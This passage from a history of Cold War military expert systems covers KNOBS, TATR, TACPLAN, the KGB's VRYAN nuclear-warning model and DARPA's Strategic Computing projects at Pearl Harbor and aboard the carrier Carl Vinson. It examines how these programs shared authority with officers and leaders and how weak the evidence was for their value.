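- On data derived from real ocean events, the program detected and classified vessels about as well as an expert, though in a restricted scene.
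- When it had to combine data from several groups of microphones, it understood the scene as well as one analyst and more thoroughly than the other.
- With the automated first step, its description of the scene was very similar to the analysts', but it reported significantly more contacts.

The extra contacts were errors caused by another contractor's signal-processing software, which the sponsor had required the team to use. The software broke some broad lines into erratic collections of narrow ones. The developers traced the problem in a later experiment and largely removed it with additional rules.

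Of the five programs, HASP/SIAP has the best evidence of good performance, since another organisation, MITRE, ran the comparison. The evidence is still thin, because the comparison involved only two analysts and Nii and colleagues quote MITRE's conclusions without scores. The experiments also set the program against the analysts, so they did not test whether an analyst would do better with the program than without it. The developers expected an analyst and the program together to be far more powerful than either alone, and in later versions they were adding ways for operators to intervene during the analysis.

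### KNOBS and the officer's own plan

KNOBS helped Air Force officers plan missions. According to Katz's *Artificial Intelligence at MITRE*, MITRE started the project in 1978 with its own money, and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center later took over the funding. Engelman's *KNOBS* (1979) described it as an experimental planning "consultant". MYCIN, an earlier consultant program, asked questions and then made a recommendation, whereas KNOBS looked for mistakes in a plan the officer proposed.

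*Interactive Frame Instantiation* (Engelman, Scarl and Berg, 1980) describes a knowledge base made up largely of frames, which are records with named slots. About 1,400 of them described targets and resources. A general frame held what was normally true of a class, such as the type of radar that accompanies a certain missile, so that nobody had to repeat it for each case. A mission was also a frame, with slots including the target, airbase, aircraft type and take-off time.

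The officer filled the slots, and constraints checked whether the entries fitted together. Each constraint had a name that led to an explanation for the user, a list of the slots it connected, and a test that their values had to pass. Suppose that an officer is planning a reconnaissance flight and has already entered North airbase. (The case is invented, but the first constraint comes from the paper.)

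1. The officer enters the 5th Wing, which is based at South. One constraint requires the wing to be at the chosen airbase. Both of its slots now have values, so the program runs the test, which fails.
2. The program displays the explanation for that constraint and marks the conflict.
3. A lower-priority constraint compares the aircraft's range with the distance from the airbase to the target. The program postpones this test because the airbase is in dispute. The officer therefore gets one useful objection instead of a list of its consequences.
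4. The officer changes the airbase to South. The first test now succeeds, and the program goes on to check the range.

The officer could also have kept North and picked another wing. Most similar software attached each constraint to a single slot and rejected any value entered there that violated it. Engelman and colleagues attached theirs to the mission as a whole because they thought it presumptuous to decide in advance which slot was "bad". When the program found two incompatible entries, the officer had to decide which one mattered more.

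KNOBS could also suggest values. Because a wing had to be at the chosen airbase, the program could list all the wings there and remove those that failed other tests. The developers noted that producing such lists is computationally impossible in general, but that many of their constraints happened to allow it.

The officer could fill in or change any slot at any time and so, unlike a MYCIN user, could volunteer information if the mission frame had a slot for it. The officer could also ask questions about the database in English.

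The program could also detect a problem late. An officer might choose an airbase that passed every test for airbases, although no wing there had suitable aircraft. The program would not detect the problem until the officer tried to choose a wing. Engelman and his colleagues called this an "existential trap" and thought the method for suggesting choices might detect it in advance, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation. They were also still designing the constraints between missions, such as those for timing a strike with its refuelling aircraft, so in 1980 staff officers still had to do much of the coordination themselves.

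Overriding the program was harder than correcting a plan. Planning normally ended when every slot had a value and no constraint was failing. A user could change a value, and someone could rewrite a constraint, but the paper mentions no way to waive a constraint for one mission. If the 5th Wing were due to move to North that evening, a good plan would fail the test, and the officer would have to change the data or the rule to make it pass. The officer held the final choice, but the people who wrote the constraints largely determined what counted as a finished plan.

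All these details come from the developers, who reported no trial with officers. They described a sensible way to catch errors but did not show how many errors officers made or how many the program caught.

### TATR and the first draft

RAND, a research organisation in California, built TATR, the "tactical air target recommender", for DARPA. Its users were targeteers, the Air Force officers who select targets for the next day's missions. Callero, Waterman and Kipps (1984) argued in *TATR* that officers could not be expected to have broad experience of this work when a war began, and that in peacetime the few experts served in scattered places. A program could collect their knowledge and let others practise with it. The prototype covered only the selection of airfield targets. Other officers would still match units to the targets and write the orders.

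The team drew the rules from long discussions with targeteers, who then used successive versions of the program and suggested changes. It wrote them in ROSIE, a programming language RAND had designed for such work, whose rules read somewhat like English. One rule rated an airfield's aircraft as a target by the share standing in the open. The rating was "excellent" above 25 percent, "very good" above 20 percent, "good" above 15 percent and "unrecommended" otherwise. A targeteer with no training in programming could read this rule and dispute the cut-offs. But a routine in another language, C, calculated the expected damage from tables of probabilities, and users could not follow that part so easily.

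The database covered four airfields from an unclassified training exercise, usually with 80 or more statements about each, including the weather forecast. Users updated it from intelligence reports. To produce a draft, TATR went through the following steps:

1. It rated the possible targets at each airfield by their importance, vulnerability and current condition.
2. For each acceptable target, it selected the aircraft that would achieve the desired damage with the lowest expected losses.
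3. It estimated how many sorties, or individual flights, the airfield could launch before and after the attack. The scarcest resource set the limit. If there were enough aircraft for 110 sorties, munitions for 120, maintenance for 150 and fuel for 100, the airfield could launch 100.
4. It ranked the airfields by the expected reduction in sorties and displayed the list.

The officer could then add or remove airfields, choose different targets or aircraft, change the desired level of damage, and edit the data or the rules. The officer could also project a plan several days ahead, then return to an earlier day and try something else. The ranking counted all sorties equally, and Callero and his colleagues expected targeteers to reorder it when, for instance, 98 sorties from one airfield were more threatening than 138 from another.

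A sample session in the report shows why these controls mattered. The first draft included two of the four airfields, with expected reductions of 402 and 18 sorties over two days. The user opened a menu to see the other two, at 14 sorties each, and added one of them. For that airfield TATR had suggested three targets, two rated "excellent" and one "good". The user tried attacking only the target rated "good", and the expected reduction was still 14. The two targets with better ratings had added nothing to the quantity by which the program ranked airfields. (Callero and colleagues explained that the rating rules took account of more than sorties, but that the user need not.)

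TATR suggested five targets at the first airfield, and the user removed two of them. This cut the number of attacking aircraft from 24 to 16, while the expected reduction in sorties fell only from 402 to 387. The user was evidently better than the program at judging whether the last 15 sorties were worth eight more aircraft, because TATR minimised losses for each target separately and did not account for whether the aircraft might be more useful elsewhere.

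The developers wrote this session to demonstrate the menus, so it does not show how an officer would behave in a war. The user had to go through several menus and run a new projection for each alternative to find the cheaper plans. Accepting the draft took no extra work, so an officer short of time might well have left it unchanged.

TATR explained its output mainly by displaying ratings and intermediate results as it calculated them, along with a projection of how many sorties each resource could still support. This was more like a spreadsheet, in which the user changes a number and sees what follows, than like MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands. It suited planners comparing alternatives, though they had to think of the alternatives first.

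RAND also divided the rules into three files according to who was supposed to change them. The tactical file held the main planning method, which users would not normally alter for a particular plan. The policy file held instructions from higher command, such as political and geographical limits. The user file held the objectives and assumptions that a targeteer could freely adjust. The menu gave access to all the rules, so keeping a targeteer from changing the policy file depended on procedure rather than the software.

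A less visible problem was that TATR's database could be wrong about earlier attacks. Until a confirmed report arrived, the program treated a planned attack as having taken place and done the expected damage. The second day's recommendations could therefore rest partly on the first day's plan, and if an attack had failed, the program might underrate a target that still needed attention.

An earlier account, *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting* (Callero, Gorlin and colleagues, 1981), described the research as a test of whether an expert system would improve targeting. The final report describes a working prototype but does not compare targeteers' plans with and without it, so the claim that it would improve decisions remained the developers' expectation. To become operational, TATR would still have needed connections to the Air Force's databases and damage calculations, as well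 as rules for escort aircraft and for dealing with air defences.

### BATTLE and TACPLAN

James Slagle and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory developed BATTLE, a program for the Marine Corps that recommended how to divide weapons among targets. A network of rules based on specialists' knowledge estimated the value of using each weapon against each target, and a search procedure then looked for the combination with the highest total value. The program chose which questions to ask by weighing how much each answer was likely to affect the result against the effort of obtaining it, which would help a commander with little time. The main accounts of BATTLE come from its developers.

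TACPLAN dealt with a more open-ended problem, the defensive plan of an Army corps, a formation of several divisions. Andriole (1986), in *The Design and Development of an Intelligent Planning Aid*, reported on the first year's work at the company Perceptronics. He criticized designers for building many earlier decision aids because the technology was available, without finding out what users needed, and for treating the user as an "operator" of the computer instead of a partner in solving the problem. His team started by videotaping six colonels and lieutenant colonels in two planning experiments at the Army War College in January 1984. The team concluded that the officers worked from goals and broke these down into smaller ones.

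The resulting design left most of the drafting to the planner, who would enter judgments in an on-screen template that connected them to stored knowledge about planning and the situation. The planner would then draw candidate plans over map images from a video disc, while rules set limits or provided suggestions. Andriole also proposed a "challenger" that would question the plan, give examples and display alternatives. This might help an officer who had overlooked something more than a list of broken constraints would, because a poor plan can still meet every constraint.

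At the end of 1984, TACPLAN was an unfinished prototype awaiting evaluation at the War College. As Andriole pointed out, a good plan can fail through bad luck and a bad one can succeed, so the result of a single exercise would be weak evidence of the quality of the planning. Six officers were enough to suggest a design, but too few to establish how corps planners in general think.

### Criticising, ranking and drafting

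These designs gave the user the same formal authority but different starting points. With KNOBS, an officer had to form at least part of a plan before the program could criticise it. Measuring the program's influence requires a record of what the officer chose unaided, and the officer's first entries could provide one if the software saved them. The record would be less useful if the officer asked for a list of suggestions before choosing anything.

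A targeteer using TATR normally began with the program's draft. The targeteer's changes would show where they disagreed with the draft, but not what plan they would have made without it. In the sample session, the first list left out two airfields, which were easy to add if someone thought to look for them.

A program that only criticizes a plan can also miss weaknesses that drafting an alternative would reveal. KNOBS flagged combinations that broke its constraints, so it might flag nothing in a plan that was workable but wasteful. TATR could compare several airfields and estimate what each attack would achieve. Its advice went further, so it had more chances to improve a plan and also to mislead the planner.

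The two roles were technically similar. MITRE adapted the KNOBS design for KNEECAP, a program for planning astronauts' activities on the Space Shuttle. Like KNOBS, it checked the user's entries and suggested acceptable values. It also had an "autoplan" command, which tried to fill all the remaining slots with a consistent set of preferred values. KNEECAP could therefore check the user's plan or write most of it, and the user could change the plan either way.

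Another MITRE program for the Shuttle, EMPRESS, checked schedules for preparing cargo and proposed partial repairs to them. Katz stressed that it would never relieve users of responsibility for independently making sure that the schedule was correct. This made clear who would be accountable, but it could be demanding in practice. Users who relied on the program to find conflicts would not be checking independently, and checking the whole schedule themselves would reduce the time it saved them.

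### From demonstrations to later systems

None of the five programs had documented regular operational use by 1984. HASP/SIAP came closest. It ran on real ocean data in real time before the project ended in 1980, but in 1982 Nii and her colleagues still wrote of what could be expected "if the system were deployed". The final report on the TATR project, from 1984, left further development open.

The designs outlasted the individual programs. By 1985 MITRE was extending KNOBS into KRS, which was meant to revise plans when resources or events changed, while changing as little of the rest of the plan as possible. MITRE had also built KBS, a demonstration program based mostly on interviews with experienced military strategists, and used some of its ideas in a logistics planning aid called OPLANNER.

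Expert systems in any field commonly stayed at the prototype stage. Martin (1986), in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, analysed a published catalogue of 179 systems. About 52 percent were research prototypes, another 30 percent were demonstration prototypes, and only 5 percent were commercial products. The catalogue was incomplete and mixed military programs with medical and industrial ones, so these figures give only a rough idea of how many military programs reached users.

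Some soldiers were becoming impatient, even as DARPA's Strategic Computing program brought new money into the field. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, quoted a general in the Army's Materiel Command who had said of artificial intelligence the year before, "It hasn't done anything for us yet." Marsh also quoted Mike McCown of the Rome Air Development Center, which had funded KNOBS. McCown complained that a program could not handle new information unless someone had given it explicit instructions for doing so, even if the information closely resembled something in its knowledge base. Specialists and programmers would therefore have to update the program continually.

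RAND's developers had expected this. They wrote that the armed forces would largely have to learn how to fight a war while fighting it, and they chose ROSIE partly so that targeteers could help revise the rules as they learned. But revising the rules would have required experienced officers to work on the program in wartime, when the staff also needed them to choose targets.

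## The KGB's computer model for nuclear warning, 1979 to 1989

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model for the country's leaders, while American laboratories built planning aids for staff officers. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It compared the overall strength of the Soviet Union with that of the United States, mainly to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so low that the United States might be tempted to strike first.

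Most of the public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review of American intelligence by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government partly declassified the review in 2015, but censors removed most details of its sources. The board had not seen the individual data in the model, so the figures below are second-hand. CIA analysts who studied the same information in the late 1980s judged it "likely" that the model existed.

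The same acronym, usually without the V, also refers to Operation RYAN, in which Soviet intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing an attack. The operation was connected to the computer program but consisted mostly of people watching buildings and reading newspapers.

### From 40,000 elements to one score

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and started using it in 1979. It measured what Soviet writers called the "correlation of forces", the combined military, economic and political strength of each side. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer, and the Politburo approved the project. According to the board, it worked roughly as follows:

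1. Military and economic specialists built a database of about 40,000 elements, each with a weight.
2. A special KGB unit of about 200 employees entered new data. Gosplan supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.
3. The program combined the elements into a score for the Soviet Union on a scale that fixed American strength at 100.
4. The KGB sent reports based on the results to the Politburo once a month.

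The specialists attached meanings to certain scores:

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

At first some in the KGB expected technological progress to improve the Soviet position, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45, well below the safe level and still above the critical level of 40. The board did not report what the leaders were supposed to do about a score between the two levels. It also gave no margin of error, without which nobody could judge whether 45 differed meaningfully from 40.

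### Specialists' judgment without their reasons

VRYAN resembled an expert system because it stored specialists' judgment and applied it to new facts. Nobody can measure how many tanks are worth a good harvest, so the weights given to such factors must have come largely from people's opinions about what wins wars. The database was loosely equivalent to an expert system's knowledge base, and the software that combined its elements was loosely equivalent to an inference engine.

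Unlike MYCIN, VRYAN is not known to have had a way to explain its scores. A Politburo member who wanted to know why the score was 45 would have had to ask the KGB. The model also did not recommend a course of action. A drop of five points could result from new American missiles, a weaker Soviet economy or a revised weight, and each would call for a different response.

An invented example with three elements instead of 40,000 shows how much the weights could matter. It assumes that the program took a weighted average, although the actual formula is unknown.

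| | Soviet level (United States = 100) | Weight, first team | Weight, second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | 90 | 60% | 10% |
| Industry | 50 | 30% | 40% |
| Technology | 20 | 10% | 50% |
| **Score** | | **71** | **39** |

Both teams agree on every fact. The first team thinks nuclear forces matter most and reports a comfortable margin. The second gives more weight to industry and technology, and its score falls below the critical threshold. Leaders who saw only the final score would not know that the difference came entirely from the weights.

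The board understood that VRYAN's elements reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. Gosplan's figures on labour and natural resources fit this description. Such resources matter greatly in a long war but much less in a nuclear exchange, where the first hour may depend on how many missiles survive and whether anyone can order their launch. A model weighted towards the earlier war could therefore show a dangerous decline because the economy was stagnating, even if the Soviet Union could still retaliate with devastating force.

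Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, found that memories of Germany's surprise attack in June 1941 shaped both Operation RYAN and Moscow's view of the threat. In 1984 Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet general, reportedly compared the situation in Europe to the weeks before that attack.

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. This assumption was questionable, because the United States had not used nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union while it was the only country that had them, until 1949, and Germany had attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 despite having fewer tanks and a smaller population. New data could not correct the assumption, because the program measured relative strength and people had decided beforehand what a low score would mean.

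### Operation RYAN and the search for signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that their main objective was to avoid missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research organisation in Washington, published the speech from Ukrainian archives. In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report on such preparations every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new.

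According to the board, none of the political officers working on the task at the London station believed that an attack was close, but they sent whatever fitted Moscow's questions. One question concerned blood drives, so they reported a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters singled out as especially interesting. In March 1984 they took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". KGB stations did not usually name their specific sources, so the message could look like secret intelligence in Moscow. Alarming reports increased the leaders' fears, which led them to demand more reports.

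It is less certain that these reports changed VRYAN's score. The board wrote that trivial items from open sources entered "the data base" but did not specify whether this was the model's database. If it was, the score would have depended partly on how hard officers searched. The developers of the sonar program HASP had warned of a similar danger.

The lists of signs made this worse. A sign is useful only if it is more common before an attack than at other times. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), from East Germany's Ministry for State Security, proposed new signs that often included both a change and its opposite. An interruption in visits by Western soldiers to East Berlin was suspicious, and so was a significant increase. It was also a sign if Western intelligence services reinforced their officers abroad, reduced their activity,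 or even kept to their usual routine when other events gave reason to expect more activity. Each sign made some sense, because an attacker may hide its preparations, but together they could make almost any behaviour look threatening.

Americans also supplied some of the evidence. The FBI noted that US agencies had given double agents material on military programs that could suggest the United States intended to strike first.

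### Whether the program could decide on war

Some press accounts have claimed that VRYAN would decide when the Soviet Union went to war. One partly censored sentence in the declassified report comes close to this, mentioning a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The censorship conceals who made this claim and on what basis.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board wrote that the model apparently was not tied to any military operational plan, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's assessments. The board believed that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The final choice therefore remained with people, who could ignore the score.

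The model may still have influenced Soviet leaders. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a model presented as a scientific measure of the strategic balance would appeal to them. Soviet military doctrine held that the side striking first with massed nuclear weapons had an overwhelming advantage, so leaders who believed both the doctrine and a low score would have had a reason to act before the United States did. According to a 1988 American intelligence estimate, the model's results may have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

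The leaders also had many other reasons to be afraid. NATO planned to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviets believed could reach Moscow in minutes, and American ships and aircraft were exercising close to Soviet territory. Fischer wrote that a KGB computer estimate in early 1981 showed the Soviet Union losing the Cold War, and that the Politburo reacted with far more alarm than the estimate expressed. But his source for the estimate was a 1995 newspaper article, so this is weak evidence that the model prompted the alert.

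The events of 1984 suggest that the score did not determine policy. The score had reached 45, the lowest value the board reported, yet in November the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, agreed to resume arms talks with the United States. To measure its influence more precisely, historians would need the monthly reports and a record of how the Politburo discussed them.

### How real was the war scare?

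VRYAN's influence also depends on how frightened the leaders already were, which historians still dispute. The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the release of nuclear weapons. The board reported that during this period Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, crews moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and the air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions.

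Two American estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. The board thought this far too confident. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets. But it admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

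Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive support the board's main point. Shortly after the exercise, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov warned publicly that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. A Soviet military journal repeated the concern in a confidential article three months later. But the archive found no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to launch nuclear weapons.

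The sceptics' best evidence is what Soviet leaders said in private. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's introduction to a large collection of East German records, Fischer was more cautious than he had been in 1997. He quoted Andropov telling the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov thought it wanted enough superiority to "checkmate" the Soviet Union without fighting. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

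The state of Operation RYAN just before Able Archer also raises doubts. The Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983) records what Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues in early October 1983. He said that the KGB had filled seven binders with ideas, but that nobody had yet made any central decisions and it was still unclear where the assessment centre would be. An organisation expecting an attack within weeks would surely have settled this. However, a slow bureaucracy can exist alongside real fear, and the alert of the air units is hard to explain as propaganda because the Soviets tried to hide many of their preparations. The evidence makes it more likely that Soviet leaders feared an eventual attack and took precautions during the exercise than that they were convinced one had begun.

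### Doubts in the Stasi records

The East Germans worked on the list of warning signs, which was separate from VRYAN's 40,000 elements. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin of the KGB visited Berlin to discuss it. Wolf (1984), the East German foreign intelligence chief, wrote in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* that Shapkin warned against being deceived by the large number of signs. Shapkin also said that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without many of the expected preparations. The list could therefore produce both false alarms and false reassurance.

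Shapkin was also cautious about computers. He told his hosts that, in Soviet experience, projects with incompatible software or incomplete logic might never be put into practice. Schaefer and colleagues attributed this remark to East German scepticism, but the note presents it as Shapkin's own advice.

The KGB still expanded the operation. It had set up a new division for RYAN in July 1984 and set aside 300 posts for the work. By April 1986, the Stasi reported that it was watching 226 of the 292 signs in the catalogue, or 77 percent, but this figure did not measure how well the signs predicted war. In the same report, the Stasi acknowledged that there was no reliable way to monitor American strategic nuclear forces, which would carry out the attack. It had also not yet decided which signs were most telling or how to use computers to assess them. Schaefer and colleagues found no numerical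 weights in the catalogue and no stated number of signs that would indicate an attack.

Wolf wrote in his memoirs that he had found these war games "a burdensome waste of time", as quoted by Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. He still organised an elaborate East German version of the system because orders from above were not open to discussion. His doubts did little to reduce the flow of reports to Moscow.

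The University of Maryland's *Project RYaN* collection shows that in April 1989 the KGB was still compiling monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack. A report from September 1987 covered NATO's elimination of nuclear missiles under a heading about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, recalled the operation as regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

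## DARPA's expert systems for fleets and pilots, 1983 to 1993

Most of the early American advisory programs never got beyond prototypes. In 1983 DARPA started a much larger effort, Strategic Computing, which lasted ten years and cost about $1 billion. It paid for faster chips, new kinds of computer, research in artificial intelligence, and expert systems meant for the armed forces.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs the program's history from documents and interviews. DARPA commissioned the work but never gave the two historians full access to its records, and it withdrew its funding before they finished. They found more and better documents in the garages and attics of former employees.

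### Selling the research through its applications

Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, drafted the first proposal in 1982. He believed that chips, computer design and artificial intelligence were close to large advances, and that American researchers had the talent to make them but too little money. He wanted to fund the research broadly and let the uses emerge from it. He liked to compare demanding to know the uses in advance to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find.

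Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, shared Kahn's goals but had to get the money. When he tried out the idea on influential members of Congress and their aides, they liked it but warned him that he would need a clear and forceful case to get $600 or $700 million. The armed services also had to want the results. Generals were unlikely to care about chip design, but they might support a system that helped a pilot hit a target.

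Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writes that Congress made the funding conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Roland and Shiman give Cooper more of the responsibility. He learned in private talks what Congress would want, but he also believed that research needed dates and measurable targets so that people could tell whether it was on course.

In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper told Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, to rewrite the plan. The new version centred on three applications, one for each service: a battle management system for the Navy, a "Pilot's Associate" for the Air Force and a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army. It worked backwards from these to the software they would need, then to the computers, then to the chips. The naval system was to assess the strength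 of both sides, propose options for a strike, simulate them, write the operations plan and explain it. The plan estimated that this would take about 20,000 rules, when existing expert systems had about 2,000.

Cooper also used Congress's alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program to build intelligent computers. He and Kahn had visited Japan and become convinced that the Japanese were far behind, but Cooper later admitted that he had used the threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with legislators. Although outside critics feared that the research would lead to autonomous weapons, Congress approved the money and President Reagan signed the bill in December 1983.

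Kahn expected research to lead to new applications, while Cooper expected the applications to drive the research. Their disagreement mattered in practice because the applications started at about the same time as the research they were supposed to draw on. Developers had to begin with existing technology and hope that better parts would arrive on schedule.

The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by advisers to the Pentagon, endorsed the three applications as a way to force progress and measure it. The report also contrasted a laboratory demonstration, which might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, with a system that people could trust with their lives, which might need 10,000 rules and have to respond in a second. Obtaining those rules from specialists could cost more than everything else combined.

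Some members of the panel were less enthusiastic. Robert Everett, the president of MITRE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers.

### The test bed at Pearl Harbor

The Navy's main project was at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. The developers planned five expert systems that would work together:

| System | Task |
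|---|---|
| FRESH (Force Requirements Expert System) | Monitor the readiness of ships and help assign them |
| CASES (Capabilities Assessment Expert System) | Compare the strength of American and hostile forces |
| CAMPSIM | Simulate the results of different courses of action, the military term for candidate plans |
| OPGEN | Draft operational plans for a given strategy |
| STRATUS | Help develop strategy for the whole region |

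The developers showed the fleet the software before it was finished. They set up a test bed, a room near the operational headquarters that received the same data as the headquarters. They isolated the room from operations so that a software mistake could not move a ship. Experienced officers and technicians tried the programs under working conditions and told the developers what was wrong with them. The Navy set the requirements, so DARPA did not have to guess what the staff needed.

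The test bed was running by March 1986. Texas Instruments and a smaller company, BTG, installed the first version of FRESH in June and demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy two months later.

This arrangement addressed a weakness of earlier projects such as TATR, which relied on data from a training exercise. At Pearl Harbor, the staff could see how FRESH handled real reports, including any that were late or incomplete. They could also stop using it at any time, because the old way of working continued next door.

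### What FRESH did when a ship broke down

Sherwood (1988), in *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*, describes how the fleet used the program. FRESH produced five-year schedules of each ship's major events. It monitored changes in readiness and proposed replacements when a ship had a serious breakdown. It also estimated how rescheduling one ship would affect the others.

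The last of these tasks makes the problem much larger than choosing a suitable ship. In the invented example of the destroyer Alder, both Birch and Cedar could reach the patrol station in time, and Birch scored higher. Now suppose that Birch is due to train with two other destroyers next week, and that Cedar has no commitments for a month:

1. A report arrives that Alder has broken down, and the program marks its patrol as uncovered.
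2. The program finds that Birch and Cedar are both ready and close enough.
3. It checks what each ship would have to give up. Sending Birch would cancel the training, and the two other destroyers would not be ready for their own patrols in the spring.
4. The officer compares a better ship now with a stronger fleet in the spring.

A rule can detect the scheduling conflict, but it cannot determine how much a spring patrol is worth unless someone has written that judgment into the program.

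Officers could also query FRESH about the fleet without requesting a recommendation, and it then worked more like a decision support system. According to Sherwood, FRESH had a menu-based interface that translated English-like commands into operations the program could carry out. The 1986 demonstration used another interface, IRUS, which recognized about 5,000 words, including naval terms and proper names, so officers could ask questions in the terms they normally used.

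An officer at Pearl Harbor probably did not speak to the computer. Roland and Shiman list IRUS under natural language, the work on interpreting what a sentence means, and report speech recognition separately. The largest speech recognition vocabulary they give for 1987 is 1,000 words. The Good Science Project, an American organisation concerned with science funding, however, describes the 5,000 words as a speech recognition vocabulary.

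Sherwood, a naval officer who observed the staff at work, thought no senior officer would accept a computer's recommendation without being able to see how it had been reached. He listed explaining its recommendations as a requirement for FRESH, but did not set out to test how well it explained them. In the Alder case, a useful explanation would have to cover the cancelled training as well as the reasons for preferring Birch.

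### From fifteen hours to ninety minutes

By 1987, Roland and Shiman report, an improved version of FRESH took ninety minutes to do tasks that had usually taken the fleet's staff fifteen hours. Sherwood independently saw that updating the picture after a breakdown and deciding what to do, which had taken several hours by hand, now took minutes. The Navy was routinely using the system to monitor the readiness of its ships in the Pacific. None of the five earlier American programs had reached routine use by 1984.

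The figures measure speed, not the quality of the decisions. If working out a plan took ninety minutes instead of fifteen hours, a staff could work out ten in the time it had needed for one, and might find a better plan. It could also accept the first plan and finish sooner. Claims that FRESH also improved accuracy are hard to assess without knowing what people counted as an accurate decision.

The Good Science Project adds that using a computer made the work more reliable, but the time saved does not prove this. A program will not skip checking a ship's schedule, but it will repeat an error in a rule every time the rule applies.

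The test bed would have allowed a better measurement, because the headquarters was still making decisions in its usual way. Experienced officers could have judged the staff's choices and FRESH's recommendations without knowing which was which. This would have worked best early on, before the staff got used to the program and began thinking of the problem in its terms.

The other systems at Pearl Harbor progressed more slowly. Work on CASES began in August 1987, nearly a year late, probably because of budget problems. Work on CAMPSIM, OPGEN and STRATUS started the following year. The Good Science Project says the Navy's battle management systems were in place and working within five years, which fits FRESH and the shipboard system but not all five Pearl Harbor systems.

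The results from CASES were also harder to check. A staff can telephone a ship to find out whether its sonar works, but it cannot verify an estimate of two fleets' relative strength without a war. The KGB had the same problem on a much larger scale with its VRYAN model. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project gave the Navy two useful expert systems for planning and analysis, presumably FRESH and CASES.

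Sherwood's thesis was about moving FRESH to the Atlantic Fleet, which still scheduled its ships by hand. The two fleets ran somewhat differently, so Sherwood had to work out which documents the program would need to read and which reports it would need to print. The rules were also a difficulty, because Texas Instruments had built FRESH around the reasoning of the Pacific staff, and that staff's idea of a good replacement might not suit the Atlantic Fleet.

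### The shipboard system

The Navy's other project put a battle management system on an aircraft carrier. It grew out of ZOG, earlier work at Carnegie Mellon University by the AI pioneer Allen Newell and colleagues. The new system, called the Combat Action Team, was to assess threats to the carrier's group of ships and recommend responses. It had three main parts:

- an expert system that recognised possible threats and announced them;
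- an interactive graphic display of the situation;
- a program that interviewed officers and turned their answers into new rules.

The interviewing program was meant to do some of the knowledge engineer's work. It was supposed to get better at forming rules as it went along, so that officers could extend the knowledge base without a programmer.

Carnegie Mellon and the Navy installed the system on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. Exercises in May convinced the Navy that it was useful, and an improved version went with the ship on a six-month deployment to the western Pacific later that year. It could not yet keep up with events in real time, which limited its value as an alarm, but a slower assessment could still help with planning.

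Secrecy caused another problem. Much of the knowledge in the system was classified, and the researchers in Pittsburgh lacked security clearances, which some of them did not want. They had to guess what kind of information the Navy would enter and develop the system with false data. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory in San Diego, where staff adjusted it and added the real knowledge. The staff removed everything classified before returning it, so the researchers could not see the knowledge their program had used.

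To reduce the problem, the Navy sent its own people to Pittsburgh for long visits. The Good Science Project thinks the arrangement worked well enough, while Roland and Shiman consider it far from ideal. To illustrate their concern, suppose a rule identifies hostile aircraft correctly in the false data but gives too many alarms at sea, because real airliners fly closer to the carrier than the researchers assumed. If the Navy is allowed to report the number of alarms but not to describe the flights that caused them, the researchers will have trouble correcting the rule.

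### AirLand Battle Management

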